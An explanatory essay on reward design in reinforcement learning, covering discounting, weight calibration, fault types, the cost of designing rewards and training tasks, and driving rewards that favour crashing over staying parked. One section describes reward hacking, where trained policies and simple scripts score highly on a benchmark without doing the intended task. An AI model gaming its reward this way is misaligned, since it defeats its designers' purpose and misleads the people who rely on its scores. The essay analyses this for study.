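# Reward design in reinforcement learning: why it costs so much effort and how rewards are calibrated

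## What a reward function is and why someone has to design it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, without supplying worked solutions, and a training algorithm adjusts that behaviour to make the total score as high as it can. Engineers train walking robots, simulated drivers, video-game characters and language models this way. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a designer who can rate solutions does not need to know how to produce one, so the agent can end up better than any human, as a Go program did in 2016. However, the scoring rule becomes the main description of the task used in training, so a mistake in the rule can cause the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

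A small wheeled robot must reach the door of a room. At each time step, the robot is in some *state*, here its position, and takes an *action*, such as rolling one square north. Training changes the robot's *policy*, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the starting square until the robot reaches the door or runs out of time. After every step, the *reward function* produces a number called the *reward*. The simplest reward function for this task gives 1 on arrival at the door and 0 at every other step.

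Training does not chase the reward of any single step. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards shrunk:

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that arrives at step 10 gets a return of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, while one that arrives at step 100 gets about 0.37. Discounting therefore encourages the robot to hurry, even though the reward has no term for speed. Both robots would get the same return if γ were 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so a robot more than one step from the door has no reason to prefer any direction. Rollouts usually involve some chance, so the algorithm maximises the expected return.

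### When the right goal makes a poor reward

The designer judges the robot by their own measure, the *task metric*, which here is whether it reached the door. A reward of 1 at the door matches that metric almost exactly, but a robot that has just started training may never reach the door to earn it. Training works by telling better attempts from worse ones, which is impossible if every attempt earns zero.

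Suppose the door is 20 squares along a corridor, the robot can move in four directions, and each attempt lasts 20 steps. A robot that moves at random will reach the door about once in a trillion attempts. A longer time limit helps a good deal in a plain corridor, because the robot can undo its errors. It helps much less if every wrong move sends the robot back to the start. In that case, a robot moving at random still needs more than a trillion steps on average to reach the door.

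Rewards like this one, which arrive rarely and often only on success, are called *sparse*; *dense* rewards arrive at most steps. Earlier theoretical work had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge may need exponentially many steps to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable with a small change, either giving the agent a negative reward for every action or changing the initial values of its estimates. If all the estimates start at zero and every action brings a negative reward, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. Two reward functions can therefore express the same goal even though an agent can learn from one and may not be able to learn from the other.

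### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a formal problem. They separated the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from what they called fitness, by which an outside judge (evolution, in their telling) assesses how the agent does over its lifetime. Fitness plays the role of the task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, puts the problem this way:

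R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))], taken over all candidate rewards R

A(R) is the policy that the training procedure A produces under the reward R, and F is the task metric used to score that policy. The designer wants the R that gives the highest expected score.

If A always found the best possible policy, and F could be written as a reward, we could simply train on F. The problem is interesting only because real training procedures are limited. Singh and colleagues showed how much those limits can matter in a toy world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and measured the fitness that agents built up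 over 75,000 steps.

Many of these rewards beat the best one based on fitness alone. The best overall gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only penalties close to that value did better than ignoring thirst. Some of the other rewards made relieving thirst so valuable that the agent ate too rarely. The simplest fitness-based reward, positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspected that, because it had no negative values, it lacked the incentive to try new actions that a penalty at each step provides.

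This toy problem is small enough to search exhaustively, but it shows that the best reward to train on can differ from what the designer cares about. A *proxy reward* is a training reward that stands in for the task metric and may diverge from it.

More recent versions of the problem define F less strictly. *RDA* (2026) replaces it with a score for how well the trained behaviour matches a text or video instruction. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studies a racing game, notes that the metric can be as hard to write down as the reward, because success is too vague or complicated to express as a number, or because measuring it requires asking human experts. In such cases the designer has to get both R and F right, and a good search for R will optimise for any errors in F.

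### One turn of the design loop

Outside toy environments, designers can rarely try every candidate reward function, so they propose one, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, revise the reward, and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the field jokingly calls this process "graduate student descent".

Suppose the robot's designer gives up on the sparse reward and instead uses a reward equal to minus the distance to the door in metres, given at every step. This reward is dense, so an untrained robot can learn from it straight away. After training, the designer watches a few rollouts and finds that the robot rolls up to a partition one metre from the door and stays there. To get in, it would have to make a 20-step detour, spending most of the way about four metres from the door. The designer now has to decide what to revise.

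The video alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests estimating the return of the bad behaviour and comparing it with the return of the same behaviour, minimally corrected. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, waiting at the partition for ever has a return of −100, and the detour has a return of about −73. The reward already favours the detour, so the fault lies in the training, which never found it. At γ = 0.9, the returns are −10 for waiting and about −35 for the detour. Waiting is then the better policy under the discounted reward, and the training was right to settle on it.

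Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that current algorithms cannot guarantee finding the optimal policy, so a correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. They argue that practitioners end up asking which reward will get a satisfactory policy out of the particular algorithm they are using. The formula above expresses the same question, and testing each guess at the answer requires another training run.

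### The textbook advice, and why designers depart from it

The distance reward also broke a rule that Sutton and Barto give in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning: designers should reward what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Sutton and Barto say hints about method belong elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. Knox and colleagues find nearly the same advice in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

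Researchers who reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving were confident that 13 rewarded some way of driving as well as its results. The rewarded behaviours included keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes, which are sensible most of the time. But a penalty for changing lanes still applies when a pedestrian is behaving erratically at the kerb and the car ought to move over.

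Carelessness is not the only reason for this. The textbook rule suits an agent that can learn from the outcome in a reasonable time, and many cannot. A drive lasts minutes or hours, and much of what makes it good or bad is known only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of thousands of small decisions were responsible. Roy describes two purposes of the reward, to let the agent learn efficiently and to make it converge on what the designer intended, and notes that they often conflict. Guidance rewards serve the first purpose at some risk to the second. The hunger-and-thirst experiment suggests that the risk can be worth taking, at least where the designer can check the result against a trustworthy metric.

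### Calibration and three kinds of fault

Even a designer who rewards only outcomes usually wants several at once and has to decide how to trade them off. *Reward calibration* means setting the relative sizes of rewards and penalties so that the behaviour the designer wants earns the highest return. Only relative sizes matter, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

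Suppose a vase stands between the robot and the door. The robot earns 1 at the door and loses w whenever it touches the vase, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The straight route takes 10 steps and hits the vase at step 5. The route around the vase takes 14 steps, but in one attempt out of five the wheels slip and the robot clips the vase at step 7. The value of w determines whether the straight route, the route around, or standing still has the highest expected return.

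| Penalty w | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| below about 0.05 | drive straight through the vase |
| about 0.05 to 4.7 | go round it |
| above about 4.7 | never move |

This window is wide, but it may narrow as requirements accumulate. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to navigate to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had a penalty weight, and they tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it. With the marker requirement alone, all seven settings met it and many also produced good navigation. With the terrain rule added, only 2 of 49 settings produced an agent that obeyed both rules and still navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 settings succeeded. This shows how hard it can be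 to find good weights by trying plausible values. It doesn't prove that none exist, because the grid was coarse and some of the failures may be failures of training.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, split reward design into deciding on the objectives, finding measurable quantities that capture them, and fitting weights to those quantities. Each step can fail on its own, so a wrong weight is only one possible fault in a reward.

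If the designer leaves out an objective, the reward has a *missing term*, and that objective carries no weight in training. Knox and colleagues describe a car whose reward covers progress towards its destination but not passenger comfort. The car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Adjusting the existing weights won't reliably fix this, because none of them applies to comfort.

A reward has a *wrong weight* when it includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions. This is why the robot drives through the vase at w = 0.01 and doesn't move at all at w = 10.

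The remaining fault is a *measurement that can be gamed*. The reward includes the objective and may give it a sensible weight, but the quantity used to measure it can rise without the objective being met. This allows *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Two raters is a small panel, but the team also wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward, so the weakness is in the measurement and not just in odd movements learned during training.

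Shi and Knox suggest measuring such an objective in several ways at once, with the measures chosen so that an agent can satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. This is good advice when such a set of measures exists, but it may be hard to know in advance whether one does.

It helps to identify the fault before revising anything, because the fix for one fault can make another worse. If the robot keeps knocking the vase over, the designer might raise the penalty from 1 to 4. But if the bump sensor misses slow contact, this change gives the robot a stronger incentive to push the vase over slowly, since doing so now avoids a penalty four times as large.

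## How much of the work and money goes into reward design

A designer who raises the penalty for breaking a vase when the fault is in the bump sensor loses working time and has to pay for another training run. Such mistakes are common enough that reward design has a reputation for taking more time and money than any other stage of a reinforcement-learning project. Whether it deserves that reputation depends on which of the two the project is short of. A robotics student mostly spends time, while a company training a language model mostly spends money on computing. There is much better evidence about the money spent than about the time.

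### Hours of human work

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues found the same in the driving research they reviewed. All eight teams that described their process to them had written a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms by hand until training produced a policy they were satisfied with.

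Nearly everyone who answered used trial and error, but neither figure measures how long it took. Someone who tried two weights in an afternoon counts the same as someone who tried two hundred over a year. The samples are also small, the two research teams overlap, and the rewards in the other 11 driving papers may have come from some other method.

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, come closer to comparing the stages. They sorted questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into 21 kinds of difficulty, then asked 65 practitioners which of these they had met. Reward came top:

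| Difficulty | Share of practitioners who had met it |
|---|---|
| Reward | 86% |
| Environment (the simulated world the agent acts in) | 83% |
| Hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm, such as its learning rate) | 80% |
| Overall design of the problem | 75% |

The gap between reward and environment is about two of the 65 respondents. Those who had met a difficulty also rated the effort of dealing with it. For reward, 44% chose "high", 28% "medium" and 28% "low". Reward design is one of the four most troublesome parts of the job by these results.

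The difficulties rank differently in the Stack Overflow questions. Nearly 29% of the questions were about basic concepts, and about 15% were about using software libraries. Among the difficulties specific to reinforcement learning, questions about hyperparameters took the longest on average to get an accepted answer. Morovati and colleagues attribute part of the difference to experience, since beginners ask about concepts and 86% of the survey's respondents had worked in the field for at least a year. If they are right, reward design may take up a larger share of a developer's work as the other parts get easier with experience.

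In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, a guide for others who train robots, doctoral student Elle calls rewards the hardest part and describes "endless months" of adjusting their scales and combinations. Elle's first project took 18 months, half of them spent learning the tools and choosing a question. Elle logged nearly 7,000 training runs for it, or about 13 a day.

In a counterexample from the same account, Elle struggled for weeks with a basic task before running a systematic hyperparameter search as a last resort. The hyperparameters turned out to be the whole problem. Elle had put off the search because it felt like too much effort compared with tinkering with the reward.

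This also makes the survey answers a little suspect. A reward function is often a few lines of code that a designer can change in a minute, so it is a natural place to start when training fails, whatever the cause. Some of the months people remember as reward design may have been spent on problems that the reward didn't cause.

None of these studies measured how long people worked, and no published study appears to have recorded the hours spent on each stage of a reinforcement-learning project. The claim that reward design takes the most human time is therefore based on people's ratings and recollections. It is plausible for robotics and driving, but there is no basis for giving a percentage.

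### Why each revision is expensive

The only general way to judge a reward function is to train a policy on it, so a programmer can't test one in a second, as they could a rewritten sorting routine.

One training run is often not enough to judge a reward, because training involves chance and the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Elle advises judging a method by its average over at least five runs with different random starting points. Testing 20 revisions of a reward this way would take 100 runs.

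The delay depends on how long each training run takes. Fast simulators have made many robot tasks quick to train, but some of the best methods for training a robot in simulation and then moving it to the real world need weeks for a single policy, according to Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*. At three weeks a run, ten successive revisions take 30 weeks. The designer spends most of that time waiting, so the revisions take much more calendar time than working time. Extra machines help only as far as the designer can plan several revisions in advance, which is difficult because a revision is usually a response to something the last policy did.

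Trying every reward takes a great deal of training even in a toy world. Booth and colleagues used a version of the hunger-and-thirst world in which a reward is four numbers, each chosen from nine values. They threw out the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. Training ten agents on each reward, for 2,000 attempts of 200 steps, takes about 21 billion steps for a single setting of the learning algorithm. A robot's reward with 15 terms, each chosen from the same nine values, would have about 200 trillion combinations, so designers have to rely on judgement to pick the few dozen worth testing.

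Designers can reduce the time and compute they spend on testing rewards. Elle recommends starting with short attempts, since picking up an object takes three seconds, not ten. Elle also recommends plotting how much each term contributes to the return. If the plot shows an agent collecting its energy bonus and ignoring the goal, the designer learns which term to change without further experiments. Designers can also stop training early while comparing rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically do this, then train for longer once they have chosen a reward. However, the reward that looks best after an hour of training may not be the one that would look best after a day.

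The share of all training runs that goes into reward design is harder to estimate. Elle's 7,000 runs are a total for the whole project, and even a perfect log might not be enough to work out that share, because a single run tests the reward, the robot's observations and the learning rate at once.

### Whether the reward or the whole environment is the bottleneck

Park and colleagues think that the field focuses too much on rewards. They see the main obstacle in robotics as *environment shaping*, which covers everything an engineer adjusts by hand to make a task learnable. This includes the reward, the quantities the robot observes, how its outputs drive the motors, the positions and goals it practises with, and the rules for ending an attempt early. By comparison, they argue, practitioners rarely change the learning algorithm. IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, needs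 only simple neural networks and default settings.

To support this, they took three robots from IsaacGymEnvs and replaced one hand-designed part of the training setup at a time with a plain version. The plain reward is sparse and expresses only the true objective. Plain actions send the policy's outputs straight to the motors as turning forces, and plain observations give the policy the simulator's entire raw state. They then retrained each robot and scored it in an environment with no shaping.

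| What the robot trained with | Humanoid | Robot hand | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hand-designed parts | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed attempts | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Single goal | not tested | 141,155 | −2,516 |

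The robots' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything. The humanoid lost about 31% of its score when it trained on a sparse reward, and more than 90% when it lost its designed actions, its designed observations or its early endings. For the robot hand, the sparse reward was fatal, but so were two of the other changes. Only for the four-legged robot did the sparse reward do the most damage, and then by a small margin. (The hand's leap with a single goal may simply reflect a closer match between its training and the test.)

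This is good evidence that a project can fail on any of these parts, but much weaker evidence about where the work goes. The humanoid's designed actions are motor forces multiplied by a scaling factor, and removing the factor reduced the score from 7,554 to 67. Its early-ending rule stops an attempt when the torso drops below a certain height. An engineer could write either one in a line or two of code. A part can be essential to the result and still take little work to get right, so the table doesn't show which part took the longest. Because people had tuned the parts to work together, removing one probably also exaggerates how much it matters.

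In an experiment more relevant to effort, Park and colleagues imagined an engineer who improves one part at a time, switching from the plain version to the human design wherever that raises the score. In all three environments they tested, there were several combinations where this engineer would get stuck because no single change helped. These dead ends differed from one another in two to four parts. Someone who keeps revising the reward may therefore be at a dead end they can escape only by changing the observations at the same time. If so, their hours go into the reward even though more work on it alone would not help.

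Eureka, a program in which a language model writes candidate designs, produced similar results. When it designed only the four-legged robot's reward, it scored 0.986, compared with 0.973 for the human design. It also did about as well as the human design when it designed only the observations. When it had to design both together, its score fell to 0.196. Automating reward design would save labour on one part of the environment, but these results suggest that it would not automate the whole project.

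However, Park and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined the task, which they acknowledge is a difficult problem. The assumption is reasonable for a robot hand that has to turn a cube, but much less so for a car, where someone must decide how much passenger comfort is worth a minute's delay. That decision is a large part of designing the reward. Their argument is therefore strongest for simulated robots with an obvious measure of success. If Park and colleagues are right about those cases, we would expect roughly the near tie between reward and environment that appears in Morovati and colleagues' survey.

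### What a language-model task costs

AI companies buy many of the tasks they use to train language models, so these tasks have market prices. A *task* here is a written request plus a *grader*, which is the test, program or model that scores each attempt. The model attempts the task in an *environment*, which consists of a setting, such as a folder of code or a working copy of a shopping website, and the actions the model can take there.

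In January 2026 Barber and Denain reported on interviews with 18 people in a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The interviewees worked at companies that sell environments and at large and small AI developers. Several agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Very complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

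The environment a task runs in is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put the cost of a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads out the cost. Over 300 tasks, the website copy adds about $67 to each task and the Slack copy adds $1,000, which is as much as many tasks cost on their own. Coding environments are cheaper to set up and often hold only one task.

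Only part of this spending goes to reward design, in the sense of deciding what earns a high score. According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), software engineers build the environment, then specialists such as doctors, lawyers and finance professionals devise the tasks, write model solutions and specify how the grader should score an attempt. The usual quoted price covers the request and the grader together, and there seems to be no published breakdown.

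The grader's share must vary widely. In coding it can be close to nothing, because programmers already wrote the tests for their own purposes. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept those that came with tests and checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from public code. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

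Office work usually has no ready-made tests, so the grader could plausibly be the larger part of the price. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task against reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. This labour cost is much like the one in robotics, except that a company has to pay it again for each new batch of tasks.

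### The compute spent on each task

Training a model on a purchased task also costs money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated how much in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, so they have an interest in concluding that buyers should pay more, but they show their calculation, and readers can substitute their own numbers.

They begin with the length of an attempt. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 an attempt at a demanding task took about 100,000 tokens, and lengths were growing roughly fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model, making $7.50 per attempt. Training compares many attempts at the same task, and they took the figure of 64 from DeepSeek's training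 of its R1 model:

500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task per run

A developer will normally use a task in more than one run. With five uses, the total comes to $2,400.

They therefore argue that if a developer is going to spend $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the task's quality, because a poor task wastes the computing too. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

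The estimate is probably too high for a typical task. Developers train on many short tasks as well as long ones, and computing costs them perhaps a third of what they charge customers for it. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and $5 per million tokens, the cost over five runs falls to $160.

On the other hand, the customer price is the right one to use if a developer is short of capacity, since every token it uses for training is one it can't sell. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research company's profile of the AI developer, gives some sign of such a shortage. It reports that Anthropic resorted to $5 billion of unusually expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. Some models also sell for much more than $15 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $50 per million for output from its Fable 5.1 model, which would bring the five-run total to $8,000.

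| Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | One run, 64 attempts | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | $32 | $160 |
| 100,000 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $50 | $1,600 | $8,000 |

Whether the task or the computing costs more therefore depends on which row is closest to the truth. On the $2,400 row, a task priced at $200 to $2,000 makes up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. On the $160 row, even a $200 task costs more than the computing.

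Erdil and colleagues also don't fully support their argument for matching spending on tasks to spending on computing. Good tasks and computing do depend on each other, and spending too little on one wastes the other, but the best ratio depends on how much quality an extra dollar buys. If the first $300 buys a sound grader and the next $2,000 only improves superficial details, a developer should stop at $300, however much it spends on computing. The range Barber and Denain heard five months later, $200 to $2,000, was still below the predicted few thousand.

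The claim about waste is more persuasive when applied to graders. Suppose a developer trains once on 25,000 tasks and spends $480 on computing for each, or $12 million in total. If one grader in ten rewards the wrong thing, the developer spends $1.2 million teaching the model the wrong behavior. The developer would record that loss as a computing expense, even though reward design caused it.

### Company budgets

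In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

This comparison is rough because it sets Anthropic's planned purchases against OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI is the larger company, and Kourabi and Patel believe it outspends Anthropic on training data overall, so its own ratio may be less lopsided. The $1 billion also excludes the salaries of staff who build environments in-house, a practice one founder said had become substantially more common. The $19 billion pays for much more than training on purchased tasks.

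Environment spending can be compared with computing costs at Anthropic, which published its accounts in late 2026 before a planned stock-market listing. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). The third quarter alone cost $9.863 billion according to Sacra, which *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts at 58% of revenue. Environment spending at a rate of $1 billion a year would be $750 million over those nine months, or 4% of the $18.808 billion total for computing and infrastructure.

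However, the $18.808 billion includes the cost of answering customers' requests. If only a quarter of it went on developing models, environment spending would equal about 16% of spending on development computing. Anthropic may also have spent more on environments than it discussed in 2025, but it would have had to spend more than six times the reported plan to match even that quarter.

Less information is available about other developers. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate covers many kinds of training data and includes no separate figure for environments.

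The largest developers spend less on reward design than on computing, because environments cost a fraction of what computing does and graders are only part of the environment budget. For a small robotics team, reward design may be the main expense. If two engineers spend half a year revising a reward on a few graphics cards the team already owns, their salaries will be by far the project's largest cost.

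## Setting weights, discounting and guidance rewards

Designers could avoid some of those training runs, because a few lines of arithmetic will often expose a bad reward before training. Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. The designer chooses quantities such as distance covered and damage done, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The weights determine how the agent makes every trade-off, including ones the designer never considered.

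### From a weighted sum to a decision

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 5 for a crash, which ends the attempt. It also loses 1 at every step, to encourage it to hurry. These numbers look reasonable, and Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, use the same +10 and −1 to illustrate a reward for crossing a grid. The safe route takes 20 steps, and there is a wall beside the starting square. Without discounting, the returns are:

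Safe route: 10 − 20 = −10

Immediate crash: −5 − 1 = −6

A well-trained robot that loses a point at every step will drive straight into a wall if crashing is the quickest way to stop losing points.

Write g for the goal reward, c for the crash penalty, s for the step penalty and n for the number of steps on the safe route. The safe route wins when g − ns is greater than −c − s, which rearranges to:

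c > (n − 1)s − g

Here the crash penalty has to exceed 9 for the robot to take the 20-step route. With a penalty of 10, a 21-step route ties with crashing, and on anything longer the robot crashes again. A 100-step route needs a penalty above 89. The designer could instead leave the crash penalty at 5 and halve the step penalty, which makes safe routes worthwhile up to 30 steps. Someone who tests only on short routes won't notice the problem until the robot faces a long one.

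A weight also has to suit the units of the quantity it multiplies. Knox and colleagues describe the reward that the creators of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, used to train a car. The reward added 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted up to 2 for driving on the pavement, up to 2 for straying into the other lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the maximum damage therefore cancelled out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The weight would make sense if damage figures ran into the hundreds of thousands instead.

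Some preferences cannot be expressed by changing the weights on existing reward terms. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. One taxi always stops halfway, while another finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete half the route on average, so they earn the same average reward whatever the weight, although Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the service that cancels. To distinguish the two, the reward needs a new term, such as a bonus for arriving.

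### How discounting changes the choice

The discount factor γ also acts as a weight, reducing rewards more the later they arrive. A reward of 10 at the hundredth step adds about 3.66 to the return at γ = 0.99 and about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9. If the agent could instead take 1 point at the first step and finish there, waiting for the 10 would give a higher return only if γ were above about 0.977.

In the crash example, discounting helps. At γ = 0.9, the crash penalty only has to exceed about 6.4, because most of the step penalties on the safe route come late and count for less. In driving, discounting usually has the opposite effect, because the reward for speeding comes immediately and the crash comes later.

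CIRL, a driving system that Knox and colleagues examined, used γ = 0.9 with ten steps a second. At each step the car received a reward equal to its speed in km/h, up to a limit, and hitting another vehicle brought a penalty of 100. The penalty for a crash five seconds, or 50 steps, away is discounted to about half a point, while one more step at 60 km/h earns 60 points. The crash would also end future speed rewards worth about 600 points at the moment of impact, but five seconds earlier, the penalty and lost rewards together are worth less than 4 points.

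Since γ applies once per step, its effect also depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps. In one of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, an agent in a racing game acted 30 times a second, so rewards lost half their value in 2.3 seconds. Another agent acted every two seconds with the same γ, so its rewards took more than two minutes to lose half their value. An engineer who halves the step length should replace γ with its square root, here about 0.995. They should also halve any reward the agent gets at every step, or its total will double.

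Knox and colleagues treat discounting as a tool that helps the training algorithm. They hold that it isn't part of the definition of a task that ends, such as a drive, so they set γ to 1 when they compared returns in the driving papers.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Nobody has to choose between a certain crash and a certain arrival. A car that sets off takes some risk of crashing, and the alternative is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues test a reward by finding the risk at which these two options are equally good:

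G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the undiscounted return, and p is the chance that a trip succeeds. The value of p that solves the equation is the *indifference point*. Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked only when the car's real chance of success is above this point.

Suppose staying parked returns 0, a successful 10 km trip returns 10, and a trip that ends in a crash returns −90. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving has the same expected return as staying parked when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9. At that point the car completes nine trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, it covers 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 km per crash. A car that crashes every 100 km therefore earns a higher return by driving than by staying parked.

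If the designer wants a million kilometres per crash, there must be 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. The crash penalty then has to be 999,995, about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

Even at the indifference point, a car that loses 90 per crash gains by crashing less, so the agent won't necessarily settle for that crash rate. The penalty matters when safety competes with something else. With these numbers, one extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the car's expected reward by 1 point per trip, so it should accept that risk for any time saving worth more than 1 point.

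Crash penalties near a million make learning hard. An untrained car crashes on most trips, and even a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips averages a reward of about −990 per trip. Staying parked earns more reward than driving until the car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips.

Crashes then become too rare to learn from. Suppose the car now crashes once in 100,000 trips and learns from batches of 1,000 trips. About 99 in 100 batches will contain no crash and average 10 points per trip, while a batch with one crash will average about −990. Cutting the crash rate by a tenth raises the average return by only 1 point per trip. The car would need about ten million trips before the random variation in its average return shrank to that size. Dividing every reward by a large number doesn't help, because the reward for arriving shrinks in the same proportion.

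Designers still have to decide what the ratio should be. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money, so that designers can add up the terms without separate weights. Governments already do this for some of the hardest cases. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure for pricing small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. Breaking traffic law is more awkward to price because the penalties include fines, time in court and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another.

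### What the driving rewards implied

Knox and colleagues examined ten of their 19 driving papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could estimate returns for nine. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Four of the nine show the pattern, with the intersection reward as one of the two exceptions:

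| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Finish the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CIRL figures show how this can happen even with a penalty that looks severe. Driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h takes 30 seconds, or 300 steps, and adds 18,000 to the reward. The crash subtracts 100, and Knox and colleagues assume that a second spent in the wrong lane subtracts another 1,000. A fifth of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty. When one term adds reward at every step and another applies only once, the designer has to compare their totals over a whole trip.

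The intersection reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but its indifference point is p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. At roughly 20 metres per crossing, that allows a crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards allows one about every kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel between crashes by multiplying the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

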